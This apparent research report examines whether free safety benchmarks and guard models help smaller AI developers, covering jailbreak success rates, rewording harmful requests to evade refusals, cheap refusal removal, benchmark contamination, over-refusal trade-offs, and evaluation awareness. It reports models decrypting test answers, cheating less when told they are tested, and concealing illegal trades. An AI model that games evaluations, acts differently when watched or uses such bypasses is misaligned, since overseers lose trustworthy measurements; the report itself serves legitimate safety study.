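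Ai2's work has also saved effort for large companies with far more money than Ai2, such as Alibaba. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba trained a Qwen model on responses to prompts from Ai2's WildJailbreak. It then checked the result with Ai2's WildGuard, partly because Alibaba's own guard model had supplied the training signal and might have rated the trained model too favorably.

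### DeepSeek's filter doesn't come with the download

DeepSeek is larger than a university group but has less money than OpenAI or Google. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the R1 model's results on six public safety benchmarks. DeepSeek ran two of them itself and took the scores for the other four from HELM, a public leaderboard at Stanford, so it benefited from both the free tests and Stanford's work in running them.

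DeepSeek also wrote 1,120 questions in Chinese and English and combined them with 2,232 jailbreak templates. It tested R1 alone and with the filter that DeepSeek uses in its own service. The filter first compares the user's message with a list of risky keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation and a written set of safety standards to another DeepSeek model, whose output determines whether the service withdraws the answer.

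| Model | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Unsafe answers, jailbreaks | Refusals, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

R1 with its filter was about as safe as the best American models of the time on DeepSeek's own test, but it gave unsafe answers to most jailbreaks without the filter. The filter also made the service less helpful, raising refusals of plain questions from 5.6% to 27.3%.

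Anyone who downloads R1 gets the model without the filter. DeepSeek published its review prompt and advised developers to build something similar, but they would still need a keyword list and a second model to do the reviewing. Copying DeepSeek's training would be harder. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the paper, describes 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, which DeepSeek used to train a model that rewarded safe answers.

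### How well do guard models work?

A guard model, which checks inputs or outputs for harm, is a ready-made alternative to a filter like DeepSeek's. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are trained to detect particular kinds of harm. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, instead reads a policy written by the developer and reasons about whether the text breaks it. *OpenAI's new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025) explains that a company that changed its policy used to need new examples and another round of training. With OpenAI's model, it can just edit the policy.

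Many guard models produce a risk score, and the developer sets the score at which the system blocks the text. François and colleagues point out that some closed services don't reveal such scores, so an open guard model gives a small developer more control.

Choosing a guard's threshold is difficult because harmful requests are usually rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and a guard catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It will catch 90 harmful requests and flag 4,995 harmless ones, so about 98% of its alarms will be false. The developer can raise the threshold and miss more harmful requests, leave it alone and annoy thousands of customers, or pay people to review the alarms.

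*HoloAegis* (2026) compares two open guard models on the same texts. The score is the chance that a guard rates a random harmful text as riskier than a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test | ShieldGemma (2 billion parameters) | WildGuard (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| XSTest | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| HarmBench | 0.34 | 0.79 |

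All three guards had a weak area. ShieldGemma did worse than guessing on HarmBench, which includes copyright violations, phishing and psychological manipulation. Google hadn't designed it to detect those. The researchers' own method, which uses far less memory, did best on HarmBench and worst on XSTest, where a guard has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar.

A developer could easily pick the wrong guard model from published rankings. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety testing, reports that ShieldGemma outperformed Llama Guard and WildGuard. That comparison probably used different tests or the larger versions of ShieldGemma, which have 9 and 27 billion parameters.

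Llama Guard has produced weak results too. In *Trust The Typical* (2026), its 1-billion-parameter version scored only 0.65 on a human-labelled test set from Ai2. But the researchers counted every adversarial prompt as harmful, even those labelled harmless, so a guard lost marks for correctly letting some prompts through.

Guard models can also score well because their training prompts resemble the test prompts. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) warns of this for guards trained on Ai2's WildGuardMix and tested on WildJailbreak, because both datasets draw on the same collection of real conversations. The paper's own method scored only modestly lower on the 412 test prompts least similar to the training data, so this similarity seems to explain only a small part of its result.

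For gpt-oss-safeguard, the main published figure comes from OpenAI's own test on multiple policies. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger version scored 46.3%, slightly ahead of the much larger GPT-5 at 43.2%, so it still failed more than half the time. It is also expensive to run, with about 40 times as many parameters as Mistral AI's guard model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it when speed matters less than good, explainable decisions, or when a developer has too few examples to train a smaller classifier. Maginative adds that OpenAI has used up to 16% of its total computing on this kind of safety reasoning in some recent launches, and a small company that did the same would have to set aside a similar share.

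### ROOST and the worry about false confidence

Developers also need software to handle the text that a guard model flags, and ROOST provides it. OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox set up ROOST in February 2025 with $27 million, partly so that smaller platforms wouldn't have to build everything themselves. ROOST also helped OpenAI test gpt-oss-safeguard and write instructions for developers.

ROOST and its partners have also open-sourced three proprietary products. Its main tools are Coop, which moderators use to review flagged material, and Osprey, which helps them investigate incidents. In June 2026, ROOST announced in *Coop 1.0* that Coop was ready for production use. That summer it began working with Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, on open guardrails for young people.

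At least one small team uses these tools. ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* presents Kyodo as an example of how a small team can manage online safety. But Coop is moderation software, so Kyodo's use of it is evidence of better moderation, not of a safer AI model. There seem to be no reliable figures on how many small developers use Llama Guard, ShieldGemma or gpt-oss-safeguard in finished products.

Early free guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma didn't meet the demand for guardrails. Both were already available when the AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and non-profits, surveyed its members about 2024 and received 110 responses. Spisak, Greco and colleagues report that members most wanted better safety evaluations, followed by automated red-teaming and better guardrails. About half the respondents came from large or established businesses, so the survey is limited evidence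 about small developers.

Some researchers worry that free guard models create false confidence. David Krueger of Mila told Nolan that open weights help attackers as well as defenders, because an attacker can test prompts on a private copy until one gets through. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford replied that determined attackers will probably succeed anyway, so a free guard is still useful against less determined ones. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected short-term problems but stronger defences in the long run. He also thought the tool would suit small businesses that couldn't train their own.

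The test results suggest that false confidence could arise in a more ordinary way, if a company installs ShieldGemma, assumes that it detects phishing, and never checks. Free policies may create the same problem. When OpenAI released a set of teen-safety policies through ROOST, it warned that they didn't reflect all of its internal safeguards. A developer that adopts them unchanged has a useful start, but less protection than OpenAI gives its own products.

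### How do open-weight models compare with the best closed ones?

Oathout and colleagues found the widest gap in their cyber test for the company Scale AI. The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of 1,849 prompts, compared with under 16% for every closed frontier model and under 1% for the best two. Scale AI tested six models in September 2026, with prompts that covered eight kinds of attack and 20 ways of persuading a model to help. Scale AI used another model to grade the answers, which counted as violations if they were offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on.

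Scale AI sells this kind of testing, including to frontier laboratories, so some of the developers it tested may be its customers. The tests also left out the follow-up questions that real attackers would ask. Even so, a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

CAISI found more mixed results in July 2026, when it examined GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with a public jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks that required an agent to turn software flaws into working attacks. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

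GLM-5.2 did better when CAISI tried to hijack it with instructions hidden in emails, calendar events and documents. None of the public attacks worked. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, it held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American models.

CAISI doesn't sell testing, but it is part of a government that wants American companies to lead. When it published an evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, NIST reported the US commerce secretary as saying it was clear that "American AI dominates". CAISI's mixed findings on GLM-5.2 suggest that it doesn't only report results that favor American companies.

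The evidence is similar for Kimi K3, a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that British and American testers found the model's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop attacks.

A pilot study by Tech Against Terrorism found that open-weight models could be among the safest. The group tested how 23 open-weight and four closed models responded to requests for help with terrorism. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports that Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from an institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. The article concludes that the dividing line in safety is not between open and closed models.

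That is the best evidence that a less wealthy developer can match a frontier one, but it has serious limits. The group collected nearly 2,500 answers, only about 90 per model. It didn't try jailbreaks. Every request was harmful, so a model that refused everything would have come first.

Familiar safety benchmarks also show little difference between some models. In July 2026 Ubicloud, which has a commercial interest in cloud computing, found that Moonshot's Kimi and NVIDIA's Nemotron scored within 1.4 points of Claude. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 78.9, about 15 points below Nemotron. NVIDIA is one of the richest companies in the world, so Nemotron's score doesn't show what a small developer can do.

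### Developer size is only one possible cause

Closed services often add filters that a downloaded model lacks. CAISI tested the American models' safeguards with filters on and GLM-5.2 without any. This fairly reflects what a customer gets from each, but it doesn't isolate how well each company trained its model. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), an early comparison of DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini, had the same problem. The researchers found a safety gap but couldn't properly explain it because they couldn't see o3-mini's full safety mechanisms.

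DeepSeek's filter cut unsafe answers to jailbreaks by about 82 percentage points. In Scale AI's test, the leading open-weight model was about 43 points behind the best two closed models. A good filter might therefore remove much of that gap, but the user would have to install it. François and colleagues say that developers who use open models face an extra burden because safety tools often duplicate one another or don't work together.

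Developers may also choose to have their models refuse less. Most people who ask for cybersecurity help are trying to defend something, so a developer could reasonably decide that its model should answer more of their requests. Training a model to refuse more harmful requests can also make it refuse more harmless ones. Version 3.0 of Ai2's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model refused 25.6% of WildJailbreak's harmful requests and answered 99.7% of the harmless ones, while version 3.1 refused 71.7% and answered 92.3%. Another open model in Ai2's comparison, K2-V2, refused 99.6% of the harmful requests but answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones.

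Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove its refusals. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point cites a case in which training on a single graphics card, for less than $200, cut a 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate to about 1%. A small developer that publishes its weights can therefore make its model as safe as a closed one in ordinary use, but not against people determined to misuse it, even with free testing tools.

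Small developers also face fewer legal requirements. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

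A developer below the threshold saves the cost of complying but has one less reason to test. The exemption can also cover companies with very capable models. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million and says it has doubled every year since 2022. Doubling again would bring it to $210 million, less than half of New York's threshold, even though investors valued the company at $65 billion in July 2026. But neither law was in force when Scale AI ran its test, so the laws can't explain much of that gap.

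### Businesses lack knowledge more often than money

Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey asked business leaders in 2025 what stopped them from putting responsible-AI measures in place. The leaders most often named gaps in knowledge and training (59%, up from 51% a year earlier). They also named limited resources or budgets (48%), regulatory uncertainty (41%) and technical limitations (38%).

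The survey covered many industries but had no respondents from China. Most of these companies probably use AI models rather than train them, so the results are only indirect evidence about small developers. They support the argument from the cost model that a free tool removes just one obstacle, since a business that doesn't know which harms to test for gets little from another one.

Free tools may help more with agents. In the survey, 62% of respondents said security and risk prevented companies from using agents fully, and 36% named gaps in tools and controls.

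Larger companies also planned to spend much more. Most of those with less than $1 billion in revenue expected to invest under $5 million in responsible AI, while 41% of those with at least $30 billion expected to invest $25 million or more. Smaller companies usually have fewer products to check, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that each product gets less attention. But hiring a specialist costs a small company about as much as it costs a large one.

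### Is the gap closing?

Small developers seem to have reached the same level of safety on older public tests. Stanford HAI reports that most models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 on the HELM Safety benchmark, while models from 2023 did worse. Some of this progress is probably real, because GLM-5.2 also refused most plain requests for cyberattacks in CAISI's private test. But when nearly all models score close to the maximum, a benchmark can't show which are safer.

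No comparable record exists for harder tests. DeepSeek-R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of jailbreaks in 2025, and Scale AI's leading open-weight model failed on 44% of prompts in 2026, but the two tests used different prompts and scoring rules. Measuring a trend would require giving the same unpublished test to small and frontier developers' models every year, with and without filters.

Even if the gap were closing, that wouldn't prove that free tools were responsible. Z.ai published no results of its own on safeguards or agent security, according to CAISI, so outsiders can't easily tell which public tests it used, if any. Ai2's experiment shows that free data can make a model safer, but frontier developers can download the same data, and Alibaba already has.

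## Do published tests produce good scores without safer models?

Published tests sometimes produce good scores without safer models. Many models refuse nearly all the harmful requests in the best-known public datasets, but comply with most of them once the wording is less obvious. A developer that reports only the public score therefore overstates how safe its model is. It is much harder to show that publishing the test caused the problem, because few researchers have compared a public test with an equally difficult new one.

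### How a score can become misleading

Test items can leak into a model's training data by accident, because people copy popular items into papers, code and other datasets. A developer can search its training data for the items. Some tests include a canary string, a unique run of characters that marks a file as test material, to make this search easier. Outsiders, who can't search the data, can check whether a model responds differently to the exact wording of a published item than to a paraphrase.

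Answers can also reach a model during a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, have spread through papers, blog posts and GitHub discussions, where a model with a search tool can come across them during the test. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. BrowseComp measures a skill rather than safety, but a published safety test has the same weakness if it gives an agent web access. Testers can catch either problem by reading the logs.

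A developer can also train a model on prompts that resemble a test's items without using the items themselves. This is usually deliberate, but not necessarily deceptive, since teaching a model to refuse requests for malware is ordinary safety training. If the model learns little beyond the typical wording of such requests, it has overfit to the benchmark. Searching the training data for test items won't reveal this, so testers have to write new prompts.

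Finally, a model can recognise a test while taking it and change its behaviour. This can happen even if the test is unpublished and the developer doesn't intend it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of saying that it might be in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. Testers can look for this by reading a model's written reasoning, examining its activations, asking it directly, or comparing its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use.

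### Refusing the wording instead of the request

The clearest evidence of misleading scores comes from *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026), in which two researchers at the data company Labelbox tested ten models on AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests. Many of the requests contain telltale wording, such as "steal" or "without getting caught". Without that wording, the mean attack success rate on AdvBench was 87.54%, up from 3.86%. On HarmBench it was 79.10%, up from 10.55%.

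The table shows the attack success rates for five of the ten models.

| Model | AdvBench, original | AdvBench, reworded | HarmBench, original | HarmBench, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9% | 82.6% | 11.0% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.4% | 79.7% | 8.5% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 81.2% | 0.5% | 89.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.5% | 85.0% | 4.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.4% | 92.3% | 21.5% | 81.0% |

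An unsafe answer to an original request counted as a success, but an answer to a reworded request also had to be practical enough to use, so looser scoring doesn't explain the rise. An OpenAI model judged both kinds of answer.

Frontier developers' models were affected almost as much as small ones. On AdvBench, the rate rose by 77 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and by 88 for the small Qwen2.5 7B. Most of the ten models are now old, though, so newer models may do better.

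More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were also nearly identical to another request in the set, by a strict measure of similarity. Golchin and Wetter removed the repeats and tested 207 requests. A developer that runs the full set may credit its model several times for refusing the same thing.

These results show that the models rely heavily on surface cues, but they don't prove contamination. A model that had never seen AdvBench could have learned from other safety training to refuse requests containing certain words. The effect was also similar on StrongREJECT, where the mean rate rose from 3.54% to 88.06%, so it isn't limited to one dataset that might have leaked. Rewording also makes the test more difficult as well as less familiar, because a request without obvious wording is harder to recognise as harmful. To show contamination, a researcher would have to find that models treat AdvBench's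 requests differently from new ones that are just as blunt.

Golchin and Wetter suspect that developers' private tests use wording similar to that of public tests, because the private tests had also found the models reasonably safe. They didn't examine any private tests, so this is only an inference. If they are right, keeping a test secret does little good when its prompts are as blunt as the public ones.

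### Comparing like with like

A mathematics study provides a template for a fair comparison. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI suspected that language models had memorised parts of GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems. They had people write a new set, GSM1k, and matched it to GSM8K on features such as the number of solution steps and how often people answered correctly. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, by up to 8 percentage points in the final version of the study, but the leading models of the time did about as well on both sets.

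A safety test can use the same design:

gap = refusal rate on public prompts − refusal rate on new prompts

The gap between a model's refusal rates on public and new prompts measures overfitting only if the two sets are equally hard to refuse. One way to check is to give both sets to an older model, trained before the public set existed. If it refuses 60% of the public prompts and 50% of the new ones, the new prompts are probably about 10 points harder. If a recent model refuses 95% of the public prompts and 70% of the new ones, only about 15 points of its 25-point gap suggest overfitting.

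A research project called Failure First shows how a difference in difficulty between two sets of prompts can be mistaken for overfitting. It tested whether models had overfitted to AdvBench by comparing their responses to 30 AdvBench prompts and to private prompts it had written in March 2026. Trinity Large Preview, a model from the company Arcee, had an attack success rate of 36.7% on AdvBench and 88.1% on the private prompts. However, the private prompts were also more sophisticated. AdvBench asks for harmful things directly, whereas the private prompts disguised the harm, for example in a series of steps that each seemed innocent. The project concluded that its evidence of overfitting was "inconclusive" and that "sophistication gap" was a better description.

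A model can look safer or less safe on new prompts than on published ones, depending on which new prompts are chosen. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano had an attack success rate of 43.3% on AdvBench, zero on one set of 15 private prompts, and 76.7% on a different set of 60.

The same project also published *Your Safety Benchmark Is Lying to You*, which makes a much bolder claim. Wedd reports that Qwen3 8B had an attack success rate of 15.3% on AdvBench and 98.3% on the private prompts, a gap of 83 points. Wedd attributes 33 of those points to harder prompts, because Nemotron's gap was 33 points, and the other 50 to contamination. But Nemotron came out more than two years after AdvBench and may have been trained on it too. Harder prompts could also affect one model more than another. Wedd acknowledges that a proper test would need new prompts in AdvBench's direct style.

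The measurements also have problems. Wedd reports Trinity's rate on the private prompts as 88.1% in one table and 56.7% in another. With the lower figure, Trinity's gap shrinks from 51 points to 20. Wedd also scored answers by searching them for typical refusal phrases. The larger Qwen3.5 returned an empty answer to 11 of 28 prompts, and the software counted each one as compliance. Correcting this reduced the model's attack success rate from 46.4% to 7.1%.

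### Guard models and unfamiliar prompts

Small developers often depend on free guard models, so it matters whether these models work on prompts that aren't public. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard did best on the public prompts, getting 91.0% right, but got only 33.8% right on the new ones. Young reports that every guard did worse on the new prompts.

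Part of this fall comes from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, so a guard that allows almost everything would do much better on the public set. Young's published totals can be used to estimate how many of the harmful prompts each guard caught, assuming it correctly allowed all ten harmless new prompts.

| Guard model | Correct, public prompts | Correct, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, public (estimate) | Harmful prompts caught, new (estimate) |
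|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 29% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 37% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 43% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 34% | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

Llama Guard's apparent 26-point drop almost disappears, because it missed most of the harmful prompts in both sets. But the three guards that did best on the public prompts still caught about half as many of the new ones, or fewer.

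Young doesn't claim to have proved contamination. The new prompts put harmful requests in a plausible business or research setting, while the public ones tend to be blunt, so the two sets differ in difficulty. Young also wrote the new prompts expecting that kind of attack to work. Whether some of them are harmful is debatable. One prompt that guards failed to detect asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many developers would want their products to answer.

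A model can perform similarly on public and new prompts and still be inaccurate on both. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest gap in accuracy between the two, at 6.5 points, and Young suggests that it may suit developers who expect unfamiliar attacks. But it classified only 56.2% of public prompts and 49.7% of new ones correctly, and it sometimes answered harmful requests instead of classifying them.

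*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even sharper fall for protectai-v2, a widely used free guard. Its F1 score was perfect on a benchmark that overlaps with public data and zero on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. F1 combines the share of attacks a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. *GuardNet* treats the drop as evidence of memorisation. However, protectai-v2's makers built it to detect prompt injection, and the JailbreakBench prompts are mostly plain requests, which may partly explain the failure.

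Young used JailbreakBench as a public test, while *GuardNet* used it as an unseen one because its attacks appeared after protectai-v2's release. Whether a test is unseen therefore depends on when the model was released. A small developer can test an older guard on prompts published after the guard came out, but this won't work for a new guard.

### A leaked test can also lower the score

Aithos' online article *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* describes an experiment in which a model seems to have done badly on a test it had seen, whereas the usual worry is that it will do too well. The test, a prompt from a November 2023 research paper, gives the model a chance to commit insider trading. Aithos wrote 200 versions of the prompt with the same meaning and ran each one 100 times.

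Alibaba's Qwen 3 traded illegally in about 31% of runs with the published prompt, but almost never when the prompt was much shorter or much longer. Llama 3.3 traded illegally in more than 85% of runs with the published prompt and hardly ever with much shorter versions. Claude Sonnet 4 never traded illegally with any version.

Aithos suggests that Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 had seen the prompt in training. If so, that exposure could plausibly have made them behave worse. The original paper reported that GPT-4 often made the illegal trade and then concealed the reason, so a model trained on discussions of the paper could have learned to continue the story the same way.

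But Aithos inferred the exposure from the models' dates and didn't find the prompt in their training data. Some models too old to have seen it also did worse on the published wording than on much shorter or longer versions. The original researchers may have happened to choose wording that works unusually well.

If leaks do have this effect, an honest developer's model may fail a well-known test that it would pass if the prompt were worded differently. An evaluator who uses only the published prompt would then underestimate how safe the model generally is, and would overestimate the safety of a model deliberately trained to refuse that prompt.

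### When a higher score only means a more capable model

A model can get a better safety score without seeing the test or receiving any extra safety training. In 2024, researchers led by Richard Ren at the Center for AI Safety combined models' results on several capability benchmarks into one score and checked how closely results on various safety benchmarks correlated with it. Many correlated closely, though some, such as certain tests of social bias, did not. A developer could therefore train a larger model and present the resulting improvement as progress on safety, which the researchers called "safetywashing".

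Benchmarks like these favour frontier developers, whose models get higher safety scores simply because they are more capable. A small developer might do careful safety work and still score lower.

In 2025, Ren and others released MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty from accuracy. It checks whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure, rather than whether those beliefs are true. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. This design stops a developer from passing off a model's knowledge as honesty, but it doesn't help if the model behaves honestly only because it has detected that it is being tested. That problem seems to get worse as models become more capable.

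### Can models recognise a test?

Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89.

The newest model in each closed family was best at recognizing tests. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.89, while the four open-weight models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. If models behave better when they notice a test, frontier models may gain more from this than small developers' models do, which could explain part of an apparent safety gap between them.

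These scores probably overstate how often models notice a test on their own, because Li and colleagues asked them directly whether they were being tested. The ranking can also change with the mix of models that wrote the sessions, since every model judged sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be more like real use than sessions written by other models. Questions chosen to bring out awareness in one model may also miss it in another.

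Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, tested Chinese models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and found that their evaluation awareness had risen from almost nothing to near the level of American models within a few months. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models that could tell they were being tested.

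Neo Research used a well-known test, developed by Anthropic, in which a model faces a threat to its goals or its continued operation. Chow reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described the scenario as probably fictional. The model may have learned about such tests from published work, or the scenario may just have been far-fetched. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so it doesn't show how much publishing tests helps models recognize them.

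### Making the test look real

Anthropic designed Petri's second version partly to make it harder for models to recognize that they are being tested. It rewrote scenarios that seemed artificial, adding specific names and background and making opportunities to misbehave less obvious. It also added a classifier, a model that checks each message from the auditor and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten.

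The table shows the median relative fall in evaluation awareness on Claude models.

| Change | Median relative fall |
|---|---|
| Rewritten scenarios only | 21.7% |
| Classifier only | 37.2% |
| Both | 47.3% |

After a relative fall of 47.3%, a model that had noticed the test in 40% of conversations would still notice it in about 21%. Anthropic also counted only cases in which the model said it might be in a test. It expected the changes to reduce unspoken awareness too, but had no firm evidence of how much.

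More realism can also make a test less effective. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative after the changes. Anthropic read the conversations and found that some models had missed or ignored the opportunity to misbehave because it now came later and among ordinary material. A lower rate of bad behaviour could therefore mean that a model did not engage with the opportunity, rather than that it considered misbehaving and decided against it.

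Even in a realistic setting, a model can recognise a test because the request is unusual. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes software, built on Petri, that imitates a coding assistant inside an AI company. The institute took real tasks from its staff's use of Claude Code and ran them in this imitation. The three Claude models it tested couldn't reliably tell the results from the originals, but they could distinguish scenarios designed to test for sabotage from ordinary work.

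### What models do when they recognise it

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such recognition has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. The direction of the effect varies between models. According to *Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, Claude models misbehave more when researchers reduce their awareness of a test, but in some other models lower awareness is associated with less concerning behaviour.

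An informal experiment from November 2026 is an example of the first pattern. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat on its task. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

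Fable 5.2 had also cheated much less than other models across the wider benchmark, in about 10% of runs compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. A developer could have advertised that as a large improvement in honesty. peralice spent a couple of days on the work, calls the findings very tentative, and measured the effect of the added sentence in only one environment.

OpenAI found the opposite pattern, with test scores making six models look less safe than they were in practice. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared the models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, where an agent on a long task met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six behaved worse in the tests.

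The gap may exist because the models misunderstood what the test was for. It was largest in the models that most often stated the wrong purpose in their reasoning. When Hsu and Arnesen told a model only that it was in a test, its performance didn't change significantly. Telling it the correct purpose raised its score substantially, and telling it a wrong one lowered the score.

This may also explain the result for Fable 5.2. The added sentence revealed both that there was a test and that it measured behaviour. A published safety test has the same problem if a model has learned from papers and online discussion what the test measures.

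Anthropic's investigators check a model's internal activity for signs that awareness of a test shaped a particular choice. They found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). As cheema complains, the system card includes little or nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to adjust the model's safety results.

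### Who can find out whether the score is real?

Any developer can train a model on public test items, because the items are free and training on a few hundred of them costs little. Small developers may be more tempted to do this, since they have fewer other ways to convince customers that their models are safe. Frontier developers have more to lose if outsiders show that a score is inflated, and outsiders are much more likely to test their models.

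A small developer can also check a score with new prompts. At ten minutes a prompt, one person could write 100 of them in about 17 hours. If the model refuses about half of these and about half of 100 public prompts, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 14 points between the two refusal rates. The developer would easily detect a fall as large as Qwen3Guard's, but confirming a gap of 5 points would take nearly 800 prompts in each set. Matching the two sets for difficulty also takes some skill, as Failure First found.

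Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with because the best check is to compare tests with real use, and a start-up preparing its first release has no records or material from real use. OpenAI has records of what its agents do for customers and has begun to track the gap between tests and use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during deployment and simulations of deployment among the company's methods. Anthropic can use material from real products to make its audits more realistic.

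There are partial substitutes. The UK institute collected its real tasks from its own staff, and a company with a few engineers who use a coding agent could do the same. EvalDetectBench is free, works with any test built for Inspect, and comes with public examples of real use. A small developer can use it to see which of its own tests are easiest for models to recognise as tests. But Li and colleagues warn that their examples probably don't match any one company's traffic.

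A frontier developer can therefore get a good public score and also check privately whether to believe it, without having to publish what it learns. A small developer may believe its good score because it has no cheap way to find out that the model behaves differently with customers. Outside evaluators can narrow this gap between developers by keeping some test items private, although unequal access to leaderboards can widen it. Private tests also have to be realistic, and the companies with the most realistic material are usually the ones whose models the evaluators want to test.

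## Who profited from shared resources in software, security and genetics?

Large companies have made money from free resources in other fields, often without taking anything away from small users. In the five cases below, users lost out mainly when nobody paid for upkeep or when an owner changed the terms.

Four patterns are easy to confuse. Free-riding means using a shared resource without contributing to it. Enclosure happens when an owner restricts something that used to be open. Under-maintenance means a resource gets too little money or work to stay in good order. Strategic openness happens when a company pays to make something public because this helps its business.

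| Resource | Who paid | Who used it | Who profited | What changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal, a malware-checking service | Google's subsidiary, antivirus firms and subscribers | The public and security firms | Contributing firms, and firms that used their results without adding a scanner | A 2016 rule: firms that make scanners must add their own to see the others' results |
| Nessus, a network scanner | Its author and his company, Tenable | 75,000 organisations, by the author's count | Tenable, and rivals that sold devices running the code | Tenable closed the code of new versions in 2005 |
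| Elasticsearch, search software | Mostly its maker, Elastic | Companies with large amounts of data to search | Elastic and Amazon | A restrictive licence in 2021, then a rival version from Amazon |
| OpenSSL, encryption software | A few developers, partly through contract work | Websites, phone makers and governments | Companies that built it into products | No new rule, but industry money after a serious flaw in 2014 |
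| Public genetic data | Merck, then a group of companies and a charity | University and company researchers | Drug companies, among others | Simultaneous release to everyone, and steps to block patents |

### Using other companies' results

VirusTotal, which began in 2004, let anyone upload a suspicious file and check it with several antivirus programs, and it gave the makers of those programs new malware to study. By 2016 the site received about 1.2 million files a day and checked them with about 60 programs, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google shakes up antivirus industry*.

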